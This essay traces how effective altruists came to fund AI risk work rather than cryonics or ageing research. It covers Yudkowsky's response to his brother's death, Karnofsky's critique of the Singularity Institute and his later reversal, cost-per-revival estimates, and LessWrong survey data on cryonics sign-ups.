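His changed opinion of superintelligent machines explains the shift better than fear for his own life does. In 1998 he had accepted that he might die, and this had not slowed him down. While he trusted the machines to know what was good, he could accept the end of humanity on their authority. Once he doubted that they would know, he had no reason left to accept it, and saving people became the main purpose of the work.

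### The death of Yehuda Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda died on 1 November 2004, aged 19. Nobody identified his body for three days, which ruled out cryonics. Yudkowsky (2004) wrote about the death to three transhumanist mailing lists, including SL4, which he had set up to discuss the Singularity.

Yudkowsky described death as an enemy. About 1.8 people died every second, he wrote, so the attack on the World Trade Center equalled half an hour of ordinary deaths, and all the patients cryonics organisations had ever preserved equalled one minute. He estimated that 20,000 people had died while he was writing. He used to say that he intended to have four living grandparents when the last star in the galaxy burned out, but he no longer expected to say it, because even if the family reached the Singularity, his brother Yehuda would not be there.

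He did not say in the letter that he was afraid to die. He did not mention extinction or future generations either, although he had been writing about extinction for years. Of the three motives, only concern for people alive now fits the whole letter, since it covers the 150,000 strangers as well as him and his family. The letter is weak evidence of whether he cared more about individual people or the distant future, because a man grieving for his brother would probably write about individuals. It is better evidence that he saw his work as a fight against death.

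His charitable giving supports that reading. He donated $1,800 to the Singularity Institute, following the Jewish custom of giving to charity on behalf of the dead. He recommended that readers who objected to the institute give instead to the Methuselah Foundation, where the biologist Aubrey de Grey was trying to defeat ageing through medical research. He called this kind of gift a donation to "an anti-death charity". Three years after publishing a design for Friendly AI, he still saw the institute as doing the same kind of work as medical research on ageing.

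He also urged readers to talk to their relatives about cryonics while there was time. He had signed up himself by 2010, when he argued about cryonics on LessWrong. His contract shows that he wanted to live, which he had never denied, but not that he worked on AI for that reason.

### What his supporters wrote back

Yudkowsky later published the letter with a collection of replies. He shortened some, and people who write to the bereaved tend to echo what they have just read, so the replies are not a fair sample of the movement. But several correspondents mentioned their own survival without being asked.

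Marc Geddes wrote that he was feeling the first signs of ageing and so had recently urged Yudkowsky to hurry. Before he found the list in 1999, a man who signed himself gabriel C had been alternately terrified and depressed at the prospect of his own death. He now had "a tiny thread of hope". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later directed research at the institute, guessed that somebody would solve the problem of death within 30 years, and conceivably within seven or eight. "Let's hope we can all hang on that long," he wrote. Geddes and gabriel C plainly hoped to be saved themselves, but Goertzel's "we all" makes his remark hard to classify.

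Others wrote about people they had lost. Giulio Prisco only read the mailing lists until his mother died, and then became active. Bill Hibbard, who had made his own proposals for safe superintelligence, lost a brother to cancer in 1997. He wrote that if an evil dictator were killing as many Americans as cancer did, the whole country would mobilise against him. Michael Dickey wanted an end to death, and also hoped to find out whether science could bring back people who had already died, an idea he took from the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov.

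The correspondents also disagreed about how many of their circle had pursued cryonics. Dickey wrote that many on the list had put a great deal of money and effort into it. Hara Ra, a cryonicist, was "appalled at the low number of extropians who have signed up". Both wanted more people to join, and neither gave a figure. Still, Hara Ra's complaint casts some doubt on the Extropians' claim that many of them had arranged to be frozen.

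Six of the messages were donations to the institute, ranging from $50 to $1,000 and totaling $2,052. Christopher Healey gave twice, and dedicated his second gift, in January 2005, to Yehuda "and the other 11,699,999 who have died since". He had multiplied 150,000 deaths a day by the 78 days that had passed. Healey saw the AI research he was funding as a way to stop people dying.

### Life-extension groups and Peter Thiel

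Geddes treated Friendly AI and medical research on ageing as parts of one programme, with medicine as the priority in the short term and AI in the longer term. He thought the chance of a successful Singularity was slipping away and humanity might be wiped out, and he asked people to give money to both causes. He had also written a chapter for a book from the Immortality Institute, which campaigned for unlimited lifespans. Its founder, Bruce Klein, had recently lost his mother in an accident, and Geddes suggested that Yudkowsky join the discussion of her death on Klein's forum.

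The two movements shared speakers as well as readers. The Singularity Institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006. Yudkowsky and Bostrom spoke about the dangers of AI on the same programme as Max More and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had recently co-written a health guide for people hoping to live until technology could keep them alive indefinitely. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, moderated the discussion.

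In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky had predicted that Silicon Valley millionaires would become the institute's main source of money, and Thiel was the first important donor among them. In 2006 he put up $100,000 to match other people's donations to the institute. That September he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation. The gap exaggerates his preference for ageing research over AI work, since the institute had only a handful of staff and could not have spent millions. He explained the larger gift by saying it could allow many people alive today to enjoy much longer lives, for themselves and their families. Yudkowsky had given almost the same reason in 2000 for refusing to delay the Singularity.

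## Why did effective altruists take up AI risk but not cryonics?

Effective altruists chose causes by asking how much good a dollar does. They took up AI risk because many of them came to believe that money spent on it could help everyone now alive and everyone who might live later. They never adopted cryonics as a cause because it offers one person a small chance of more life for a sum that could save many strangers. The movement took years to settle its view of AI risk, and the man who did most to bring its money to the problem began as a critic of the Singularity Institute.

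### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with proven results. That year Karnofsky met several people from Yudkowsky's circle, including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016) that they told him about the danger from AI and pointed him to Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste", which argues that reducing existential risk does the most good. So the impartial argument was in use before effective altruism had a name. But altruism did not seem to Karnofsky to be a clear focus of the group, whose blogs were mostly about rationality. He warned that the people he met may not have been typical.

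In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But at first he did not think the institute was a good place to donate. Few people with relevant expertise had endorsed its ideas, and he assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish.

GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute, and in 2012 he gave his reasons at length. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three main objections:

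- **A "Friendly" superintelligence would still be extremely dangerous.** Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody could test the theory before betting everything on it.
- **The institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI.** Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called such a program a tool, and a program that carries out its own plans an agent. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool unless somebody chose otherwise.
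- **Its predictions were too specific.** The institute expected a sudden jump to superintelligence. Karnofsky thought that ordinary AI tools might first change the world so much that earlier theories of Friendliness became useless.

He concluded that the institute's research would increase the risk of extinction if it affected that risk at all. He also doubted that the organisation was competent. It had published little for its size, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Its famous supporters did not impress him either. He had found no statement in which Peter Thiel or Ray Kurzweil endorsed its specific views, and he suggested they might support it because of the Singularity Summit or a general interest in ambitious technology.

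Some supporters had told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. Yudkowsky had named this kind of reasoning "Pascal's Mugging", after an imagined mugger who demands money and promises an absurdly large reward in return. Karnofsky rejected it and pointed out that Yudkowsky and Vassar did too.

Karnofsky criticized the institute but praised what he saw as its staff's sincere wish to help the world, and he called reducing the risk of extinction a relatively promising area for philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and replied that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing.

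### Beckstead, Muehlhauser and the far future

In his 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that what matters most in expectation (weighting each outcome by its probability) is how our actions affect the course of our descendants' lives over millions, billions and trillions of years. Humanity could survive for a very long time, so almost all the good it might ever do lies ahead. An action that slightly improves that future can therefore matter more than one with large but short-lived benefits.

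MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), which Muehlhauser wrote, applied this to the institute's work. Beckstead had suggested a five-step version to him, without necessarily endorsing it:

1. To a first approximation, only the future of humanity matters.
2. The way machine intelligence develops will affect that future far more than anything else.
3. So there is a strong presumption in favour of any project that makes it develop better.
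4. Friendly AI research is the most promising project of that kind.
5. So there is a strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

Suppose humanity lasts another billion years at its present size, with lives of 80 years. About 10<sup>17</sup> people would then live in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100 billion of those lives in expectation, compared with 8,000 if only people now alive count.

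This shows how much the first step adds, but also that AI work could be worthwhile without it. GiveWell's recent estimates of the cost of saving a life through its top charities are mostly between $3,000 and $6,000. At $5,000 each, saving 8,000 lives would cost $40 million. A donor who cared only about people now alive should prefer AI work if $40 million could cut the risk by more than one in a million. Counting future people makes AI work a good buy even if that money cuts the risk by far less.

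Muehlhauser compared the second step to launching a probe to settle distant star systems that will soon be out of reach. Nothing people did on Earth would affect those systems unless it changed what the probe carried. He thought that superintelligence was probably inevitable and that the values its builders gave it could override every other trend. The Extropians had also expected machines to transform everything.

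He thought the fourth step was the most doubtful, and listed alternatives such as research on strategy, better forecasting and spreading effective altruism itself. Karnofsky had criticized the same step a year earlier. Someone could also reject the ethical assumptions behind the first step, for example by refusing to give up a sure benefit for a small chance of a huge one.

Muehlhauser opens his article by stating that MIRI was founded on the premise that Friendly AI might be a particularly efficient way to do as much good as possible. MIRI (2014) repeated this in a profile for a book on effective altruism, and its first reason was that future people vastly outnumber those alive now. This is a selective account of the institute's origins. Yudkowsky did want to do good in 2000, but he wrote about ending 150,000 deaths a day and wanted superintelligence built quickly. By 2013 the institute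 was addressing donors who compared charities, and it described its past in their terms.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was advocating work on AI risk. He summarized his reasons in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published on the website of Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell.

Karnofsky's opinion of the experts had changed most. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in AI and learned that their colleagues mostly hadn't thought about the problem or were afraid of looking unserious if they raised it. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Karnofsky expected researchers to ignore or attack it, because its message resembled what MIRI had been saying for years without much success. Instead the book drew a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines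 the right values was a real problem. Reports from a 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico convinced Karnofsky that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

He also gave up much of his argument about tools. Researchers were excited about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and this seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools. He found that staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford generally argued that the dangerous scenarios had at least a 1% or 10% chance, rather than relying on tiny probabilities.

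Karnofsky admitted that changes in his social circle had played a part, though he considered it a minor one. By 2016 he shared a house with Beckstead, who also worked at Open Philanthropy. People are poor judges of how much their friends influence them, so he may have underestimated the effect. But his reasons can be checked against events, and none of them depends on a wish to live longer.

He also did not base his decision on Beckstead's first step alone. In a recorded conversation about existential risk (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), Karnofsky preferred to talk about global catastrophic risks, a broader category that includes disasters that would leave survivors. He doubted there was a very sharp distinction between the two. Anyone who cares mainly about people now alive would agree, since they would consider the deaths of seven billion people almost as bad as the deaths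 of eight billion.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by three criteria: importance (how much good solving the problem would do), neglectedness (how little money and attention it already gets) and tractability (how much progress extra money could buy). In his 2016 announcement, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky rated AI risk extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability.

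He had worried that AI risk might no longer be neglected, since the publicity around *Superintelligence*, a widely signed open letter and a large gift from Elon Musk might have attracted so much money that Open Philanthropy had little to add. After reviewing the field in 2015, he decided that plenty remained to be done. He had also come to expect transformative AI sooner, which made the cause more urgent.

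Under these criteria, people are supposed to change causes when the evidence changes. In 2015 Muehlhauser left MIRI to investigate nutrition science and other areas for Open Philanthropy. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) presented his departure as a useful exchange between groups with a common outlook. Such a move would have been harder for people who hoped that superintelligence would save their own lives, although one man's career is weak evidence about a whole movement.

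Cryonics scores well on neglectedness, since very few scientists work on it. It scores much lower on tractability and importance, because nobody knows whether revival is possible and each contract covers only one person. People on LessWrong had been arguing about this since 2010, well before Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation.

### The 2010 dispute over cryonics

In *You Only Live Twice*, Yudkowsky urged his readers to sign up for cryonics, arguing that more people had probably died while putting it off than had ever been preserved. In January 2010, he wrote *Normal Cryonics* after attending a gathering in Florida where young people with cryonics contracts met older ones. It describes how ordinary the attendees seemed: they were scientists, programmers and sound technicians, and some had signed up their children at birth.

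He put the annual cost at about $300 and asked readers to imagine a world in which everyone already had a contract. He thought few people would cancel theirs to save $300 a year and face the stares of their colleagues. He also wrote that any parent who could afford to sign up their children and did not was "a lousy parent". He still wrote of death as an enemy, as he had after his brother died, and he did not mention AI in the post.

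Yudkowsky compared the cost of cryonics with that of cinema tickets and restaurant meals, a fair comparison if people would otherwise spend the money on those. In August a LessWrong post, *Against Cryonics & For Cost-Effective Charity*, compared it with charity instead. The post accepts that signing up is an understandable personal choice for some people, but argues that anyone who signs up, or urges others to, out of general concern for humanity would do more good by giving the money to an effective charity. The economist Tyler Cowen had already asked why people did not save someone else's life instead. Muehlhauser later included the post in an effective altruism reading list.

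Robin Hanson had tried to answer this objection a month earlier. In *Cryonics as charity*, Hanson (2010) argued that cryonics becomes easier to get as more people use it, unlike goods such as space on a crowded road. Each new customer lowers the cost for the next and makes the practice look more normal, which improves everyone's chance of revival. The contributor doubted that this would happen, because the stigma was too strong. Commenters objected that the post used current prices. They argued that cryonics could become a cost-effective way to save lives, but only if enough people signed up.

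Yudkowsky had guessed that cryonics might cost $30 a year on a large scale, a tenth of the usual figure. But a tenfold fall in price would not be enough to match GiveWell's charities, which save a life for $5,000. If the chance of revival was 10%, preserving a head would have to cost about $500 for each expected revival to cost the same. Cryonics would be worth considering as a charity at that price, but nobody has shown that it could be done so cheaply.

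Other participants disagreed about how cryonics would affect the wider cause. Some thought it gave people an extra reason to care about the distant future, and so could lead them to work on existential risk. Others feared its reputation would make everyone who thought seriously about the future look ridiculous. Karnofsky's account of 2007 gives the second group some support, since he had counted the "wacky" reputation of MIRI's ideas as evidence against them.

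Vassar, by then the president of the Singularity Institute, had not paid for his own preservation. When a reader commenting on *Normal Cryonics* worried about waking up in the future without friends, Vassar offered to be her friend if she would pay for his contract, because his own budget was going to existential risk. The offer was partly a joke, but it shows that even the head of the institute might put AI work before his own preservation when he could not pay for both.

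### The price of one revival

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who gave much of his income to charity, made the best-known attempt to estimate the odds. Kaufman (2011), in *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, listed everything that might go wrong, put a probability on each, and multiplied the chances of getting past every obstacle. The estimate has three main stages, plus a 5% allowance for anything he had missed:

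- **Getting frozen properly: 14%.** His largest worry was that current methods fail to preserve everything that matters, which he thought as likely as not.
- **Staying frozen: 20%.** He allowed a 30% chance that everyone dies and a further 20% chance that society collapses. He also allowed for the provider going bankrupt or letting its patients thaw.
- **Being revived: 7%.** He thought people might never develop the technology, or might have no interest in using it on him.

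These gave him odds of 1 in 567. Commenters objected that many of the obstacles were related. A society rich enough to scan a frozen brain, for example, would probably also be rich enough to run it on a computer. Treating such steps as independent underestimates the chance of success. Kaufman replied that each of his figures already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. That is the right method, but it is hard to apply consistently to some 30 guesses. Another commenter pointed out that adding steps to the list can only lower the answer.

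A year later, Kaufman put the same questions to friends on a bus home from New York. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* lists overall answers ranging from better than 1 in 5 to his own 1 in 1,500. Kaufman had become more pessimistic after reading a comment by a neuroscientist who specialised in synapses, and he now gave a 95% chance that current methods do not preserve enough. Kelly, another passenger, put that chance at zero.

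The median answer in the 2023 LessWrong census was 10%, assuming no global catastrophe happens first. Accounting for the chance of catastrophe, using Kaufman's two figures, lowers it to 5.6%. The table shows Alcor's current prices divided by each estimate.

| Chance of revival | Cost per expected revival, head only ($80,000) | Cost per expected revival, whole body ($220,000) | Lives the head-only sum would save at $5,000 each |
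|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 567 (Kaufman, 2011) | $45 million | $125 million | about 9,100 |
| 5.6% (census median, allowing for catastrophe) | $1.4 million | $3.9 million | about 290 |
| 10% (census median) | $800,000 | $2.2 million | 160 |
| 100% | $80,000 | $220,000 | 16 |

The main conclusion holds whichever probability is used, because the last row shows that preserving a head would cost as much as saving 16 people even if revival were certain. The figures are rough, however. Some of the failures Kaufman counts, such as botched paperwork, occur before Alcor receives any money, and if these cost nothing, his $45 million falls to about $31 million.

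Timing also helps the case for cryonics, because a life insurance policy pays out decades after the member joins. At 3% interest after inflation, $80,000 due in 40 years is worth about $25,000 today, and 40 years of dues at $1,200 a year are worth about $28,000. The total of about $53,000 is still enough to save ten people. Others thought the true cost was much higher. A cryonicist guessed in *Would You Like Another Plate of This?* that a whole-body patient who joined Alcor at 35 would pay $500,000 to $750,000 in 2010 dollars, counting insurance, dues, final expenses and lost investment returns.

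Supporters can also argue that a revived person might live for thousands of years, while a child saved from malaria gains perhaps 60. At a 10% chance of revival, a patient would have to expect about 9,600 extra years to match 160 children. Kaufman considered this argument in a footnote but thought such a long life was much less likely than revival. Some of the children might also gain very long lives, since they could still be alive when medicine defeats ageing.

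### Why a selfish buyer can ignore the comparison

These calculations matter to someone choosing how to help other people, but few effective altruists spend all their money that way. Members of Giving What We Can, for example, may spend nine-tenths of their income as they like. If a member would otherwise buy a better car, paying for cryonics takes nothing from charity. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, cryonics customers usually pay for themselves, so the only economic loss falls on their heirs.

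Kaufman reasoned this way. He noted that even if cryonics had a 1 in 2 chance of working, it would save fewer lives per dollar than the health charity VillageReach, so the money had to come out of his "money spent on me" budget. He decided he would pay $10,000 a year for a guarantee of not dying. A cryonics contract cost about $300 a year, so he would sign up if the odds of success were better than 1 in 33. He estimated that they were much worse, so he did not sign up. In 2012 he wrote that his main objection to cryonics was that it probably would not work.

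A less pessimistic person might reasonably choose cryonics. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, based largely on the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. At that value, $80,000 is worth paying for any chance of survival better than about 1 in 160. The census median is well above that threshold, while Kaufman's estimate of 1 in 567 is below it. The comparison is approximate, because the official figure reflects the loss of ordinary remaining years, not the chance of life in an unknown future.

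Charity may also be a respectable excuse, since some people who cite the cost of cryonics would probably refuse it at any price. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Steve Harris, an Alcor member since 1987, told a story about the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl. When a cryonics organisation invited Pohl to join, he said that the chance was not worth the expense. The organisation then offered to preserve him free, for the publicity. After much prodding, Pohl admitted that he could not get past what Harris called the "creep factor".

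Others object to the selfishness itself. According to Econlib, Hanson's wife, Peggy, regarded his plan as "cosmic selfishness". A strict utilitarian would agree, since strict utilitarianism forbids spending large sums on oneself when the money could do far more for others. It would also forbid most holidays, and effective altruists generally do not ask that much of their members. Cryonics therefore remained a private purchase, while AI risk received charitable money and full-time staff.

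### Would longer lives be better for the world?

The cost comparison does not settle the question for life extension research, because one successful treatment could help everybody. Causes related to ageing kill about 100,000 people a day. If a billion dollars of research brought an effective treatment forward by two days, it would save about 200,000 lives at $5,000 each, which is close to the cost per life saved by GiveWell's charities. Emanuele Ascani assessed ageing research in a similar way in an EA Forum series that began in 2019, asking how much sooner the research would bring "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining lives every year. The weakness of this method is that nobody knows whether a billion dollars would bring a treatment forward by two days, two years or not at all.

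Open Philanthropy reviewed ageing research in *Mechanisms of Aging* (2017). Researchers were studying several processes that damage the body with age, and the US National Institute on Aging already paid for much of the basic science. The institute's budget is now more than $4 billion a year, though a large share goes to Alzheimer's disease. Ageing was therefore far less neglected than AI risk, and Open Philanthropy did not make it a focus area. Its 2025 list of causes included farm animal welfare, forecasting and scientific research, but not ageing.

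The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing on poverty inspired many effective altruists, had already questioned whether longer lives would be a gain. In a 1991 essay, "Research into Aging", he imagined a drug that would double the human lifespan. If the planet can support only a limited number of people, those who took the drug would have to have fewer children. Singer also supposed that the extra years, though good, would be a little less happy than the earlier ones, because life would lose some of its freshness. There would then be fewer people, and they would be less happy on average. He concluded that it would be better not to develop the drug.

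Suppose there is room for ten billion people and each year before the age of 75 is worth 10 units of happiness, while each later year is worth 8. Over 150 years, two successive generations living to 75 would enjoy 15 trillion units. A single generation living to 150 would enjoy 13.5 trillion, or 10% less.

Singer's argument assumes that the happiness of people who might be born matters as much as that of people who already exist, and Beckstead's case for the far future depends on much the same assumption. On a person-affecting view, a child who is never conceived loses nothing, while a person who dies at 75 instead of 150 loses 75 good years. If possible people count fully, extinction is incomparably worse than other catastrophes, but it matters little whether one long-lived person lives through a given century or two people with ordinary lifespans do. The impartial motive therefore raises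 the value of AI safety and lowers that of life extension. Some utilitarians apply the same reasoning to cryonics, and see little moral difference between reviving someone who died and creating a new person later.

Supporters of life extension can challenge both of Singer's factual assumptions. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, so longer lives there might slow a decline in population without crowding anybody out. Over the very long run that Beckstead had in mind, humanity might also settle other planets, so the limit on population would no longer be fixed. As for happiness, a treatment that kept people biologically young might preserve much of the freshness that Singer expected them to lose. Death also causes grief that a birth does not undo, and a society spends about 20 years raising and educating a replacement for each experienced adult it loses.

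Another worry is that long-lived rulers would entrench their power. The economist Bryan Caplan raised it in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), noting that the harshest dictatorships have often become less repressive after the leader died, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin. A ruler who never aged would remove that opportunity for reform. The worry has sounded less far-fetched since September 2025, when a live microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150.

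The record of dictators who died in office suggests that this effect is limited. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Most dictatorships have ways of replacing a dead leader, so a dictator's death seldom frees a country. Surviving regimes can still reform, as they did after Stalin and Mao died. An immortal tyrant who controlled the whole world would be far worse, and effective altruists who worry about permanent dictatorship take that possibility seriously. But withholding medicine from eight billion people would be a very harmful way to guard against one, and a powerful ruler would be among the likeliest to get the treatment anyway.

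In a 2020 EA Forum post, Matthew Barnett considered whether ending ageing might change the distant future, for example by affecting population and how people think about the long term. In the 1990s, More had argued that people who expected to live for centuries would be less reckless. Effective altruists who accept this have a reason to fund ageing research beyond the benefit to patients, but there is little evidence for More's claim because nobody has lived that long.

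The prospect of superintelligence gave effective altruists another reason to choose AI over medicine. Muehlhauser thought superintelligence would override other trends. If so, a superintelligence with good values would soon cure ageing, and one with bad values would make the cure irrelevant. On that reasoning, medical research matters mainly for people who would die before superintelligence arrived, so the case for funding it is stronger the further off that date seems.

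## Did fewer people sign up for cryonics?

Rationalists do not seem to have lost interest in cryonics. In LessWrong's surveys, 4.4% of those who answered the question had signed up in 2011 and 4.6% in 2023. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for AI safety researchers. The share of them who have signed up has probably fallen, most likely because the field has taken on many people who never wanted cryonics rather than because early researchers changed their minds.

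### What the LessWrong surveys found

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, surveyed the site's readers in 2009, and he and others have repeated the survey irregularly since. Respondents report whether they have signed up for cryonics and how likely they think it is to work. The Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research on preserving brains, reports in *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* that respondents estimate the probability that "an average person cryonically frozen today will be successfully restored to life", assuming that no global catastrophe destroys civilisation first.

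| Year | Respondents | Signed up | Signed up or would like to | Average estimate that it works | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 3 (1.8%) | – | 22.3% | 10% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 47 (4.4%) | – | 21.1% | 10% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 44 (3.9%) | 30% | 18.5% | 8% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | at least 18 | – | – | – |
| 2014 | 1,503 | – | 31% | 22.3% | 10% |
| 2016 | 2,565 | 47 (1.8%) | – | – | – |
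| 2022 | 186 | 5 (2.9%) | 35% | 21.5% | 10% |
| 2023 | 558 | 24 (4.6%) | 34% | 22.8% | 10% |

Dashes mark missing figures. The percentages in the third and fourth columns are shares of the people who answered the cryonics question, except in 2014 and 2016, when they are shares of all respondents. By 2012, and possibly earlier, "signed up" also included people who were finishing the paperwork.

*2011 Survey Results* notes that the share signed up had more than doubled since 2009, but the 2009 figure is based on three people. The low figure for 2016 is no more reliable. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, 47 people had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, the same number as in 2011, in a sample more than twice as large. The organisers had also recruited readers of the blogs that many LessWrong writers had moved to by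 then. People also drop out of long surveys, so the share depends on how many answered the cryonics question. Only 1,766 answered a question about their frustrations with the site, and if about as many answered the one on cryonics, the share was 2.7%. Later surveys give the total for 2016 as 3,083, which would make the share even lower.

The recent samples are small. In *2022 Survey Results*, five of the 172 people who answered had contracts, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from 1% to 7%. Comparing 2011 with 2023 is safer, but could still miss a real rise or fall of about two percentage points.

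Interest in signing up has held steady too. About three in ten respondents had signed up or said they would like to in 2012 and 2014, and slightly more did in 2022 and 2023. The share who rejected cryonics outright was 31% in 2009, 36% in 2011, 24% in 2012 and 2014, and 29% in both recent surveys. The answer options changed after 2011, which may explain some of the movement. In 2023, 24 people had a contract and 113 wanted one but hadn't got around to it, so 82% of the combined group had put it off. Gillett and colleagues found almost the same share, 81%, among Americans who said they intended to be preserved.

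The share signed up may have fallen among people with the same length of membership. The median respondent had been reading the site for two years in 2012 and five in 2023. Long-standing members sign up much more often than newcomers, so the overall share should have risen if nothing else had changed. Nobody has published a comparison that controls for length of membership, which would settle this.

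### Less need for a fallback

The surveys also ask when the Singularity will happen. In 2011 the median guess was 2080 and the median respondent was 25, so a typical reader would have been 94 when it came. In 2023 the median guess was 2040 and the median respondent was 29, so a typical reader would be 46. A typical reader in 2011 needed a medical breakthrough or a cryonics contract to see the Singularity, but by 2023 most readers could expect to live that long without either.

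Sign-ups did not clearly fall. But people who bought cryonics only as a bridge to the Singularity should have become less interested as the date drew closer, and so should people who became convinced that AI would kill everyone, including the patients in storage. Some members may want it in case they die of cancer or in a road accident in the meantime. Others may have signed up years ago and kept paying.

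Hopes of a very long life have not declined either. In the surveys, the median estimate of the chance that someone alive at the time would live to 1,000 was 20% in 2009, 10% in 2011, 25% in 2022 and 20% in 2023.

### Doubters who signed up

In 2012 and 2013, Alexander noticed that long-standing members thought cryonics less likely to work than newcomers did, yet far more of them had signed up. He defined newcomers as people who had found the community less than six months earlier and had no karma, the points that readers award for good contributions. Long-standing members had been there for more than two years and had over 1,000 points.

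The 2013 survey included 93 newcomers and 134 long-standing members. The newcomers put the chance of revival at 21% on average, and the long-standing members at 15%. The difference was only marginally significant, but the 2012 survey had shown the same pattern, with averages of 15% and 12%. None of the newcomers had signed up for cryonics, compared with 13% of the long-standing members, and almost half of the newcomers rejected the idea entirely, compared with a quarter of the long-standing members.

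Alexander thought that experienced members had learned to act on their conclusions. He imagined a badly run lottery that sells only ten tickets, at $1 each, for a prize of $1 million. One man works out that a ticket is worth far more than it costs and finds this interesting, but doesn't buy one because he thinks only foolish people play lotteries. Another does the same calculation and buys all ten. The second man is no better at arithmetic and might even be less optimistic about his chances, but he takes the answer seriously.

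If Alexander was right, signing up for cryonics reflects a willingness to bet on long odds as much as a strong wish to live. Sign-ups could then fall simply because a community had become more conventional.

Critics offered more ordinary explanations. Newcomers had been around for 1.3 months on average, hardly enough time to arrange a contract. Long-standing members were probably older and had more money. People who already liked cryonics may have been more likely to stay on a site whose founder recommended it. Those who stayed also made friends with members who had signed up. One commenter objected to treating time spent on LessWrong as a measure of rationality. Another said that Alexander no longer endorses the post.

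Mitchell Porter, a reader, pointed out that the averages might combine two quite different groups, and another reader checked this using the public data. Among members with at least 1,000 points in 2013, the 18 who had signed up gave cryonics a 27% chance on average, compared with 12% for the 105 who had not. The average for long-standing members was low largely because 32 of them had ruled cryonics out and put the chance below 1%.

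However, the most hopeful members were the 29 who wanted a contract but had not got one, with an average estimate of 32%. In 2023, too, the median estimate was higher among people who were putting off signing up (30%) than among those who had signed up (17.5%). Belief separates people who want to be preserved from people who don't, but it doesn't explain who finishes the paperwork, and Alexander's idea may still be right about that step.

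Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent researcher, tried to settle the matter in *LessWrong and cryonics*. He pooled the surveys from 2009 to 2014, left out people who said they had answered an earlier one, and was left with 3,920 responses. He ranked each person's attitude to cryonics on a scale from firm refusal to a signed contract, and looked at how it varied with karma and with the estimated chance of success:

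- Attitude and estimated chance had a correlation of 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.
- Attitude and karma had a correlation of only 0.06.
- Karma and estimated chance had a correlation of −0.04.

All three correlations have the signs that Alexander's explanation predicts, but two of them are tiny. A correlation of 0.27 means that people's estimates account for about 7% of the variation in attitude, and a correlation of 0.06 means that karma accounts for less than 0.5%. Branwen also plotted the estimates and found that they clustered around 12% as karma rose, which counts against the idea that experienced members sign up because they are overconfident.

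He then described two models. In one, experience affects signing up only by changing what people believe about cryonics. In the other, it also has a direct effect, as Alexander supposed. Branwen published the code to compare them but did not report a conclusion. A clear result was unlikely, because more than a third of the responses lacked at least one of the three answers he needed and few respondents had contracts.

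### Readers who were tired of the subject

In the 2016 LessWrong survey, 252 of the 1,766 people who answered the question about frustrations (14%) chose the site's interest in cryonics. The Brain Preservation Foundation attributes that interest partly to the influence of Yudkowsky and Hanson. No figure is available for other years, so it is unclear whether annoyance was growing. But the result shows that cryonics was still conspicuous in 2016, several years after effective altruists had started to argue for AI safety in other terms.

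A wider group of readers was less interested. In 2021 Alexander advertised a survey about cryonics on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. Of the roughly 2,550 people who said whether they had signed up, 1,140 (45%) had not and did not intend to. The comparable figure on LessWrong was 29% in both 2022 and 2023, though the comparison is rough because the two surveys offered different answer choices. The blog's figure is probably too low for its readers as a whole, since people who found cryonics silly had little reason to fill in a survey about it.

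### Sign-ups at Oxford and membership totals

The closest thing to evidence about AI risk researchers concerns the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024. British newspapers reported in June 2013 that three of its researchers had signed up for cryonics. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had chosen to have only their heads frozen, and Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety, had chosen to have his whole body frozen.

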